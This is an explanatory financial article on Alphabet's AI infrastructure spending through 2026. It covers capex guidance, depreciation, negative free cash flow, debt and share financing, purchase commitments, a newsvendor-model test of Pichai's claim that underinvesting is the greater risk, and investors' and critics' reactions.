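# Alphabet's AI capital spending and the frontier AI race

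## How much has Alphabet spent on AI infrastructure, and how has it paid?

Alphabet is the American company that owns Google, which set it up as a holding company in 2015. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* list its sources of revenue as online advertising, cloud services for businesses, and other products such as subscriptions and devices. Revenue was $403 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. Google Cloud, the fastest-growing large part of the group, rents computing power and software to other organisations, including rival AI developers. Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and the AI-written answers in its search engine.

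The present wave of spending goes back to November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot answered questions in full sentences, which made it an obvious competitor to search engines, and its popularity showed that a mass market existed for large language models, a technology that Google's own researchers had helped to invent. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, and running it for users takes more, so a company that wanted to put AI into products with billions of users had to build data centres first. Alphabet's capital spending hardly changed in 2023 and began to rise steeply in 2024, the year in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting.

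### The accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which here are mainly servers, chips, data centres and networks. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its spending or results. Depreciation is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex.

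Suppose Alphabet buys $6 billion of servers with a useful life of six years. It pays the full price upfront, which reduces that year's free cash flow by $6 billion. The purchase reduces that year's profit by only $1 billion, because accountants spread the cost evenly over the six years. In each of the next five years, Alphabet pays nothing more for the servers but still deducts $1 billion from its profit.

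When capex grows quickly, a company's profit looks stronger for a while because depreciation lags spending. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 and charged $8.4 billion of depreciation. Depreciation is catching up. It rose from $15.3 billion in 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 49% higher than a year earlier. Most of the cost of this year's servers will be deducted from profit in later years, regardless of how much the servers earn.

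### The spending and the forecasts

| Year | Capex | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $31 billion | |
| 2023 | about $32 billion | little change |
| 2024 | about $52.5 billion | +63% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | +74% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $195–205 billion | more than double |

Alphabet raised its forecast for 2025 capital spending twice, from about $75 billion in February to $85 billion in July, and then to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October. It spent $91.4 billion that year, 22% more than the February forecast.

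Alphabet's first forecast for its 2026 capital spending, which Pichai announced on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), was $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice the 2025 total. On the *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, raised both ends of the range by $5 billion. She attributed the increase to the purchase of Intersect, a company that supplies data centres and energy infrastructure, so it is weak evidence that Alphabet wanted to spend more in general. Alphabet made a larger increase in July, to $195 billion to $205 billion, when analysts had on average expected $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). It kept that range in October.

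Alphabet spent $132 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the final quarter to land within the range. That is roughly twice what it spent in all of 2023. The company has warned that the supply of parts and the timing of payments can shift the reported number, so a miss would not necessarily mean its plans had changed.

Reports of Alphabet's 2027 capex plan conflict. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives an expected figure of $300 billion without naming anyone who expects it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), attributes a forecast of more than $300 billion to Alphabet itself. That attribution fits poorly with Ashkenazi's statements. In April she told analysts that 2027 capex would "significantly increase" and that she would give the number on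 a later call. In October, according to Gerut, she again put off the details, this time to the fourth quarter. The $300 billion is best treated as an outside estimate. It is plausible, since it would mean growth of about 50%, slower than in any year since 2023.

Alphabet's closest peers in spending on this scale are the other hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centres and rent out computing power. Gerut puts the group's combined spending at $2 trillion in two years but does not break it down by company.

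### What the money buys

Alphabet spends the overwhelming majority of its capex on what it calls technical infrastructure. About 60% of that goes to servers and about 40% to data centres and networking equipment. This split held through late 2025 and early 2026, and Alphabet kept it in its July plan. At the middle of the 2026 range, it implies roughly $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for data centres and networking equipment. The main AI chips in the servers are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Alphabet buys from Nvidia, and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs itself.

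A data centre can stay in use for decades, while a server wears out or falls behind newer models within a few years. More than half of the money is therefore going into equipment that Alphabet will have to replace fairly soon to keep its position, so a single year of heavy spending is not enough.

Ashkenazi named four uses for the computing capacity in February 2026: developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) at Google DeepMind, improving Google's consumer services and advertising, meeting demand from cloud customers, and supporting smaller ventures such as the robotaxi company Waymo. Alphabet does not have enough capacity for all of them. Although the company usually justifies its capex by pointing to customers' orders, Pichai said in April, when asked how he divides the capacity, that planning starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier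 models. He called this "a core principle". He also said that cloud revenue would have been higher that quarter if Alphabet had been able to meet demand.

### From its own cash to other people's

For the first two years of the rise in capital spending, Alphabet's operations comfortably covered the cost. Free cash flow was $60.8 billion in the twelve months to June 2024. In 2025 it was $73.3 billion, even though capex rose by 74%, because operations brought in $164.7 billion. Alphabet reported in its annual filing that it raised debt in 2025 and expected to enter into more finance leases, mainly for data centres. These leases are long-term rentals that work much like loans. The company still ended 2025 with $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities, against $46.5 billion of long-term debt.

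In 2026 capex overtook the cash coming in.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

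Small differences between the columns are due to rounding. Free cash flow was $19.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 73% from the previous twelve months.

Capex is the main cause, but it does not fully explain the last row. Operating income rose by 30% in the third quarter of 2026 while cash from operations fell by 13%. Rijo traces most of the difference to working capital, the money tied up in inventory, unpaid invoices and the like. Changes in working capital added $3.8 billion to Alphabet's cash in the third quarter of 2025 but absorbed $17.4 billion a year later. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet's earnings release gives no reason for the increase, but the company has begun to sell complete TPU systems to customers, and unsold or undelivered hardware could explain it. Without the $21.2 billion swing in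 working capital, free cash flow for the quarter would have been positive, at about $12 billion.

Some of that swing may reverse, but only a large reversal would matter soon. A third negative quarter looks likely, because Alphabet will spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter if it keeps to its guidance, and its operations brought in no more than $52.4 billion in any of the five quarters above.

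Alphabet has covered the gap with outside funding. In June 2026 it announced it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment group. In the presentation for that offering, Alphabet (2026) described a "balanced" plan to pay for its investments with operating cash flow, debt and equity. Alphabet never has to repay equity, which is money raised by selling shares, but issuing new shares leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller percentage of the company. Borrowing doesn't reduce their ownership, but the company must repay the debt with interest.

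In the third quarter Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion from new shares. The share money may be part of the $84.8 billion, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice. The $41.1 billion total was more than four times the quarter's shortfall, which suggests that the company was raising money for future spending as well as current bills. Long-term debt had reached $77.5 billion by the end of March, and in September it was about 479% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网.

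Within a year, Alphabet went from buying back its shares to issuing them. In a buyback, a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares, which returns money to investors and gives each remaining share a larger claim on profits. Alphabet spent $11.5 billion on buybacks in the third quarter of 2025 and $5.5 billion in the fourth, but nothing in the third quarter of 2026.

Alphabet is not in financial distress. It earned $26.2 billion for its common stockholders in that quarter, even after a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies. But it no longer pays for its data centres only out of its own cash. It also sells notes and shares every few months, so it needs lenders and investors, as well as its board, to keep supporting the plan.

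### What Alphabet has promised to pay later

Beyond the capex it has already paid for, Alphabet has signed contracts for later years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts these at $1.08 trillion, based on the quarterly filing of October 2026, with some payments falling after 2031. The total includes $924.4 billion in purchase commitments and $130.5 billion in data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started.

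Alphabet's purchase commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, Chang (2026) reported in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. That was close to $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026). The commitments grew by another $113 billion in the three months after June.

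The commitments cover more than future capex. Shopifreaks lists chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences among them. Electricity and video rights are running costs, and chips that Google buys to resell count as inventory. Adding the commitments to the capex guidance would count some spending twice, because part of each year's capex pays for contracts that Alphabet signed earlier. About $200.7 billion of the June figure was short-term, and the rest is spread over years.

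The commitments leave Alphabet little room to slow down. It can lower its spending guidance at any time, but suppliers can hold it to signed orders. If it decided in 2027 that it had built too much, it would still have to pay for a good part of what it had ordered.

Rijo also counts $98.5 billion in guarantees that Alphabet has given on other firms' data centres and power equipment. Adding them in full would take the total to about $1.15 trillion, so the $1.08 trillion must leave out most or all of them. Alphabet pays only if the tenants fail to. They would be most likely to fail in a slump in demand for AI computing, when Alphabet's own data centres would also be short of customers.

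## Why does Pichai call underinvesting the greater risk, and is he right?

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held on 23 July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry was about to build too much. He said the hyperscalers had been short of capacity a year earlier, but supply was now closer to meeting demand. If capital spending kept growing at the same rate, they might have too much capacity in 2025. He also asked what return the spending would earn. Pichai answered that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here", but gave no figure for the return.

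Pichai had three reasons. AI serves all of Alphabet's businesses, so a single investment can benefit Search, YouTube, Cloud and the smaller ventures. Surplus infrastructure lasts a long time, and Alphabet can use it for other things. And failing to be at the front of the technology would hurt Alphabet far more than owning too many computers.

The last three words of his answer limit the claim to Alphabet, which had plenty of spare cash in 2024 and large businesses of its own that could use machines that would otherwise sit idle. A company that borrows to build data centres and only rents them out could not make the same argument. Alphabet was also spending less then, with capex of $13 billion in that quarter, about a fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

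### A rule for how much to build

Operations research, the mathematics of business decisions, has a standard model for choices of this kind, called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor orders papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each paper short costs the vendor a lost profit, Cu. Each paper left over costs whatever the vendor paid for it and cannot get back, Co. The best order is the quantity Q at which

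P(demand ≤ Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The vendor should stock newspapers until the probability of meeting all demand equals the cost of being one paper short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of one unsold paper.

Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than Alphabet's forecasts, that the capacity Alphabet will need is equally likely to cost anything from $100 billion to $200 billion. If each dollar of shortage costs four times as much as each dollar of surplus, the ratio is 4/5, and Alphabet should build $180 billion. If the two costs are equal, it should build $150 billion, the midpoint of the range. At $180 billion, the next dollar of capacity has a one-in-five chance of being needed and a four-in-five chance of being wasted. Because a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, these two risks balance. Building the full $200 billion would remove all risk of a shortage, but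 the average cost of getting the quantity wrong would be 25% higher than at $180 billion.

If Pichai's asymmetry is real, it justifies building above the middle forecast, but not without limit. Two managers who agree on the relative risks can still be $50 billion apart because their demand forecasts differ. Someone who accepts the 4:1 ratio but expects demand between $50 billion and $150 billion would build $130 billion.

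Lost cloud sales alone probably do not make underinvesting far more costly than overinvesting. Alphabet reported a Google Cloud operating margin of 32.9% for the first quarter of 2026, so turning away a dollar of cloud revenue loses about 33 cents of profit. For underinvesting to cost four times as much as overinvesting, the idle capacity that could have earned that dollar would have to cost only about 8 cents, which is hard to believe in a business that needs so much equipment. This test is rough, because an average margin is a poor guide to the next contract, and Pichai declined in April to discuss margins on the largest AI deals. A large asymmetry would have to come from customers who leave for good, or from Alphabet losing its position in search and frontier AI.

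### What surplus capacity is worth

Pichai's point about reuse is strongest for buildings. Ashkenazi told analysts on Alphabet's February 2026 call that a data-centre building may depreciate over 40 years or longer, though other components have shorter lives. But most of the money goes on servers, which age much faster.

Nobody knows exactly how fast AI hardware loses its value. Alphabet lengthened the accounting life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, which reduced that year's depreciation by about $3.9 billion. Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the hyperscalers were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over far longer than a product cycle of two to three years. But Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure,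 said in 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were still fully in use.

These observations are compatible. Customers will take any chip that works during a shortage, but in a glut they can choose newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. When Pichai spoke in July 2024, Google's latest TPU, Trillium, had nearly five times the peak computing performance of the TPU v5e and was 67% more energy-efficient. Full use of old chips in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what they would be worth if Alphabet had too many chips.

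The length of the surplus matters as much as its size. Suppose Alphabet spends $6 billion on servers that last six years and $4 billion on buildings that last 40, but doesn't need any of them for a year. During that year, the servers lose $1 billion of their value and the buildings lose $0.1 billion. If investors expect an 8% return, tying up the $10 billion costs another $0.8 billion. The total cost is $1.9 billion, about a fifth of what Alphabet spent. If the servers last only three years, it is $2.9 billion. Pichai is right that a company can absorb a loss of that size, but if the surplus lasted three years, the three-year servers would be worth nothing by the time anyone needed them.

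Spending on servers is already raising Alphabet's depreciation. Rijo reports a charge of $8.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.6% of revenue, up from 5.5% a year before. The roughly $120 billion of servers in the 2026 plan would add about $20 billion a year over a six-year life, nearly as much as Alphabet's total depreciation in 2025.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a condition that AI infrastructure has to meet each year to pay for itself:

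AI revenue ≥ CapEx / L + Opex + rK

K is the capital invested, L is the useful life of the equipment in years, Opex is the cost of running it (power, cooling, staff and maintenance), and r is the return investors require. For $120 billion of servers with a six-year life and a required return of 8%, depreciation and the required return together come to about $30 billion a year, before running costs. With a three-year life, they come to about $50 billion.

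Once Alphabet has bought a server, it makes sense to keep it running as long as its work is worth more than the running costs. But the purchase was only worthwhile if that work also covers depreciation and the return on capital. If the value of the work falls between those two levels, reusing the server reduces the loss but doesn't justify the purchase. Pichai's answer in 2024 showed only that Alphabet could find useful work for spare machines, which is an easy standard to meet. When the new use is internal, as when Search takes over capacity meant for cloud customers, outsiders also can't easily tell whether the work is worth enough to justify the purchase.

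A surplus would also probably come at a bad time, because if demand for AI disappointed generally, the machines' other uses would lose value too. Wang and Chen compare the danger to the overbuilding of telecom fibre in the early 2000s, when the cables eventually proved useful but the financing and the timing were often wrong. Unused fibre, however, stayed usable until demand arrived. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that when a podcast host asked about railways and fibre in October, Pichai accepted that bottlenecks or economic shocks could lead to overbuilding, but expected the planned capacity to be used over time. That expectation is reasonable for buildings, but less so for servers, which become obsolete sooner.

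### One pool of chips, several businesses

The claim that AI serves every business at once is truer of models than of chips. Google can put the same Gemini model into Search, Gmail and Cloud without using it up, and by July 2024 all six of its products with more than two billion monthly users ran on Gemini. But if Google DeepMind uses an hour of a chip's time for training, no customer can rent that hour.

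While computing is scarce, Alphabet's businesses compete for the same machines. Ashkenazi said in February that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to Cloud. Google DeepMind, Search, advertising, YouTube and the smaller ventures share the rest. DeepMind's frontier work gets priority, and Pichai said in the October interview that this meant "forgoing short-term revenues". He did not estimate how much revenue, or how much capacity the research takes. Over the preceding year, Alphabet even leased short-term capacity from others to help some of its customers.

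Sharing capacity helps more when one of Alphabet's businesses needs less than it expected. Ashkenazi said at a conference in March that the company mostly uses TPUs for its own work and can move that capacity wherever it is needed (Alphabet, 2026). If cloud orders fell short, Search or DeepMind could use the machines, so the surplus would cost Alphabet less than it would cost a company with a single line of business. This advantage supports Pichai's choice to limit the claim to Alphabet, as long as demand does not fall short in all the businesses at once.

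Alphabet's dealings with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, further spread the risk of its AI spending. Anthropic competes directly with Google DeepMind, yet Google Cloud was already offering Claude in 2024. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Pichai said that Alphabet would also sell TPU hardware to selected customers for their own data centres, and that frontier AI labs were among those interested.

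Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its shares in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. It does not break the gain down by company. The value of such holdings can also fall quickly, as the $8.7 billion loss in the next quarter showed.

These ties make it less costly for Alphabet to fall behind in models. If Claude beats Gemini, Alphabet loses some customers for its models but earns more from chips, cloud services and its shares in Anthropic. But the ties also expose Alphabet to several losses at once in a slump. Wang and Chen hypothesize that the danger of a bubble grows when companies justify capital spending by demand from firms whose revenue depends on continued AI spending elsewhere. If investors stopped funding AI developers,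 Alphabet could lose cloud revenue, buyers for its chips and the value of its shares in those developers in the same year.

### What it costs to fall behind

Heavy spending has not put Alphabet clearly in front. On the July 2026 earnings call, analysts asked why the next Gemini model was late and whether Google had given up the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai replied that Google was still at the frontier in many respects but needed to improve at coding, including coding by AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

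Capex is a poor measure of what each developer spends on its models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so much of its cost appears in the capital spending of the companies that own the data centres. Some of Alphabet's own capex pays for machines that Anthropic uses, and Gemini gets only part of the computing that Alphabet buys. The rankings show that a laboratory can lead without owning its data centres and that owning a great many does not guarantee the lead, but they are not evidence that a laboratory could lead with little computing.

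Being in second or third place hasn't hurt Alphabet much so far either. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% and its operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, just before Pichai conceded the gap in coding. Cloud revenue grew by 103% in the following quarter. Part of that growth may come from renting machines to the labs that are ahead of it.

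Earlier on the July 2024 call, Pichai remarked that the leading models were converging on roughly the same basic capabilities. If rivals can match each other within months, being first for a while is worth less than his answer to Sandler implied. Falling out of the leading group altogether would be more serious, because Google would then depend on competitors for the technology inside its search engine. The good results of 2026 do not show what would happen in that case, because Google stayed close to the front.

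The fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to give DeepMind the computing it needs, but a much weaker reason for the half or more that goes to Cloud, where Alphabet has to earn its return from ordinary contracts.

### The same argument in 2026

Sandler's glut did not arrive. In February 2026, with capex set to double, Pichai told analysts he expected Alphabet to remain short of supply all year. Asked what kept him up at night, he named computing capacity and the limits on power, land and supply chains. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*, read the answer as concern about the surge in capex and the time needed to turn it into working data centres. Pichai mentioned getting the investments right for the long term, but most of his answer was about shortages.

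By October, Pichai was saying that Alphabet's current supply reflected choices he had made in 2024, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. He added that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much. On that evidence, Alphabet built too little, and Pichai was right in 2024 to worry more about underinvesting than overinvesting.

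The shortage is weaker evidence about the return on the spending. Customers want more computing than Alphabet can supply at today's prices, but some of them are AI developers that pay partly with investors' money. A bigger budget would not have removed the whole shortage, because a company can build only so much within a year, as Ashkenazi pointed out in March. Under the newsvendor rule with a 4:1 ratio, demand should exceed supply about one time in five, but by March Alphabet had ended several quarters in a row with more cloud demand than it could meet. Either its forecasts were too low or it could not build as much as it wanted. Both explanations favour Pichai over the critics of 2024, but neither is evidence that another $200 billion will pay off.

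In October 2026, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, argued for building early. Lake quotes her as saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late." Alphabet plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so, like the newsvendor, it has to commit before it knows the demand. A longer wait also widens the range of possible outcomes. If the range in the earlier illustration grew to between $50 billion and $250 billion, the middle forecast would still be $150 billion, but the best amount to build at a 4:1 ratio would rise from $180 billion to $210 billion.

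Porat's reasoning applies best to land, power connections and buildings. They take years to prepare and keep their value for decades, so an excess costs relatively little. Servers lose value quickly, so Alphabet could in principle build extra data centres and install servers only when orders came in. That would protect against underinvesting at a lower cost than buying everything early. But Pichai says lead times in the supply chain are growing, and Alphabet has already signed large purchase commitments, which both limit this option. Ashkenazi has also described a different aim, which is to have chips and buildings ready at the same time so that neither sits idle.

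The newsvendor rule treats the cost of being short of capacity as fixed, but for Alphabet that cost depends on what its rivals build. A customer whom Google Cloud turns away may wait if Amazon and Microsoft are short too, but if they have room, the customer leaves and may not come back. Whether Alphabet's models are behind also depends on how good its rivals' models are. Rivals' building can make a surplus more costly too, because a general glut would push down the price of computing. But if losing customers and position is the larger danger, as Pichai believes, every data centre a rival builds gives Alphabet a reason to build another, and vice versa.

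## How have investors and analysts judged the spending?

Investors had doubts from the start. In July 2024, Pichai was defending a quarter in which Alphabet spent about $1 billion more on capex than analysts expected and YouTube's advertising revenue fell short of forecasts. The shares fell about 5% the next day. Reactions in 2026 varied much more.

| Results | Capex guidance for 2026 | Compared with | Share price |
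|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $175–185 billion | $119.5 billion expected by analysts | −0.6% |
| April 2026 | $180–190 billion | $175–185 billion before | +10.0% |
| July 2026 | $195–205 billion | $187.8 billion expected by analysts | −6.9% |
| October 2026 | $195–205 billion | no change | −12.6% |

The first three share moves come from a data vendor's summary, FN2's *Alphabet Inc. earnings overview*. It also lists a 1.6% rise for October, which contradicts every news report of that day, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

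By far the biggest surprise about capex came in February. The midpoint of Alphabet's new range was about $60 billion above analysts' expectations, according to Investing.com's *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears* (2026). The shares fell more than 3% in early trading but recovered most of that by the close. Alphabet had beaten forecasts for revenue and profit, and its shares had risen 65% in 2025. Christopher Ballard of the investment firm Check Capital Management said the plan would increase Alphabet's chances of sustaining its growth.

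In April Alphabet raised its guidance and its shares jumped, even though Ashkenazi warned that depreciation and energy costs would keep reducing profits. Durán, writing for the news site Capital Brief, reported that search revenue had grown by 19% and total revenue had beaten expectations.

The July results were more mixed. Revenue of $119.8 billion beat the forecast of $116.9 billion, but adjusted earnings of $2.85 a share missed by 4 cents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Alphabet also reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 listing, and analysts asked why the next Gemini model was late.

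Ojha, in *Beat, Build, Bleed*, jokes that Big Tech earnings now follow a formula in which a company reports enormous growth and a shortage of capacity and raises its capex, and then its shares fall. Alphabet's April results do not fit the formula, and larger capex surprises did not bring larger falls. The shares fell less than 1% after a $60 billion surprise in February, 7% after one of about $12 billion in July, and furthest in October, when the guidance did not change. Perhaps investors minded the spending less while Alphabet could still pay for it out of its own cash, but four sets of results are too few to be sure.

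### What happened in October

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026. The Associated Press story *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (Choe, 2026) calls it the worst day since the shares began trading, and NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) calls it the biggest one-day percentage fall since the 2004 listing. Alphabet's market value dropped from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026).

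News outlets disagreed about why Alphabet's stock fell. Fox Business' *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026) blamed AI spending, while Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) pointed first to weak advertising sales and a revenue miss. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, so a general fall in the market was not the reason.

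Alphabet gave investors little new guidance on capital spending. The surprises were in advertising and profit. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, while analysts had expected 15%. Google's total advertising revenue was $82 billion, below the forecast of $83.4 billion.

Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, below the forecast of about $3.01 reported in TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). The independent analyst Luke Lango dismissed the paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings as "accounting noise", in a note that Gerut quotes. That loss took 55 cents off earnings per share, but without it Alphabet would have earned about $2.67, still 11% below the forecast.

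Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, said exchange rates were the largest reason that growth in search advertising had slowed since the second quarter. He also said that AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, earns less from advertising. The company's filing gives some reason to worry about more than exchange rates, because they affect the dollar price of a click and the slowdown was in the number of clicks. Paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the average price per click rose by 4% in both periods, Rijo reports. Meanwhile, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. AI answers could explain this combination if they left people with less reason to click on adverts, although the click figures also cover Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

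A $1.4 billion shortfall in one quarter's advertising revenue can hardly explain a $510 billion fall in Alphabet's value, so investors must have become more pessimistic about later years. Capital spending probably added to their pessimism, because advertising provides much of the money for the data centres. If advertising grows more slowly and the building plans stay the same, Alphabet has to borrow more or sell more shares. Borrowing was also expensive, as the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.3% earlier that month, its highest level since 2002.

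### The supporters' case

Google Cloud is the best evidence that the spending pays. Its revenue growth sped up for a whole year, and businesses rarely grow faster as they get bigger, even briefly. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* reported growth of 34% in the third quarter of 2025. Growth then rose to 48%, 63%, 82% and 103% in the next four quarters, and revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

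Cloud has also become more profitable. Trefis' *Google Has The Best Problem Money Can't Quite Buy* (2026) notes Cloud's operating margin rose from 17.8% to 32.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote in October that investors had worried the margin had peaked, but it widened again, to 36.2%.

Alphabet's order backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, grew from $155 billion in September 2025 to $567.7 billion a year later. The later figure equals more than four and a half years of Cloud revenue at the latest quarter's rate. When markets fell over AI spending in November 2025, the analyst Shay Boloor told Fortune (2025) that the spending was not "speculative enthusiasm" but "unmet demand sitting in backlog". Cloud's growth over the following year supports that view.

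Alphabet agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for use of graphics processing units to ease its shortage of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE. Ashkenazi warned in July that renting more outside capacity would put modest pressure on margins in the near term, but said it would let Alphabet keep adding customers. The technology analyst Dan Ives considered the Cloud results in October more important than the weaker figure for search.

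Two details make the Cloud figures a little less impressive. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the third quarter's growth. Alphabet is paid only once for a chip it sells, while a rented chip brings in revenue every quarter. The backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, though that is only 3% of the total. A larger worry is how much of the rest depends on AI developers that need investors' money to pay their bills.

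### The critics' case

David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, acknowledged in October that Cloud had done what it was supposed to do. "The problem is everything else," he wrote. He worried that AI might be hurting the search business. NPR connects this fear with the "innovator's dilemma", Harvard professor Clayton Christensen's 1997 theory. According to the theory, a successful company risks its current profits if it adopts a disruptive technology and its future profits if it leaves the technology to others. By that reasoning, Alphabet is paying for technology that could weaken the business that funds it. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive who still owns shares in the company, is more optimistic because Google helped to invent the technology.

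Lango wrote that investors were selling because Alphabet was now paying for AI with "shareholders' money instead of its own cash". He thought the demand was real, and called the problem one of funding.

Other critics doubt the returns. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, a commentary using figures up to February 2026, Dubach estimates that the whole industry earned $40 billion to $60 billion directly from AI in 2025 while spending about $300 billion on AI infrastructure. He expects revenue of perhaps $80 billion to $120 billion in 2026, against capex of $450 billion. The comparison is too harsh because it sets one year's revenue against equipment that will earn money for several years. It is also already dated, since Google Cloud alone now takes in more than $30 billion a quarter, though not all of that comes from AI.

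Dubach's point about prices has held up better. The cost of running a model of a given ability fell about 280-fold between 2020 and early 2026. Cheaper AI attracts more use, which could more than make up for the lower price, but falling prices leave a data centre's owner less time to earn back the cost of its chips. Dubach also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save him from bankruptcy. Alphabet has advertising profits to absorb such a mistake, but many of its AI customers do not.

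In October 2026, Chris Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, made the bleakest forecast. He said the most likely long-term outcome of the AI boom was massive "capital destruction" in the United States, because cheap Chinese open-source models could turn language models into a commodity and leave American developers unable to charge enough to justify the investment. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, put this to Ruth Porat, who called it "illogical", saying that demand was so strong that Alphabet was short of capacity.

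Porat's reply is a good answer to doubts about demand for the computing, but Wood was talking about what it will earn in the long run. Wood's argument is stronger against companies that sell models than against those that rent out chips, because an open-source model also needs a data centre, and Google could host it. The danger for Alphabet is that Gemini would earn less and that some of its largest cloud customers, which also sell models, could no longer pay. Shontell thinks Alphabet can afford its bets and that companies with less capital are more vulnerable.

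Much of the industry's spending now depends on lenders. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

### Is the spending a prisoner's dilemma?

Some investors think competition is forcing the companies to spend. Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, called the situation "a little bit of a prisoner's dilemma", according to Briefly's *Big Tech's huge AI spend*. He said a company has to invest because its peers are investing, or it will end up in a weaker competitive position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a choice that is better for them whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had.

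In July 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, described a "cycle of competitive escalation." The following week, Pichai made his remark about underinvesting, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said something similar on a podcast. NBC DFW reported that Zuckerberg saw a "meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding but thought their decision was rational, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Cahn took both statements as confirmation that game theory and the fear of missing out, rather than actual revenue, were driving capex.

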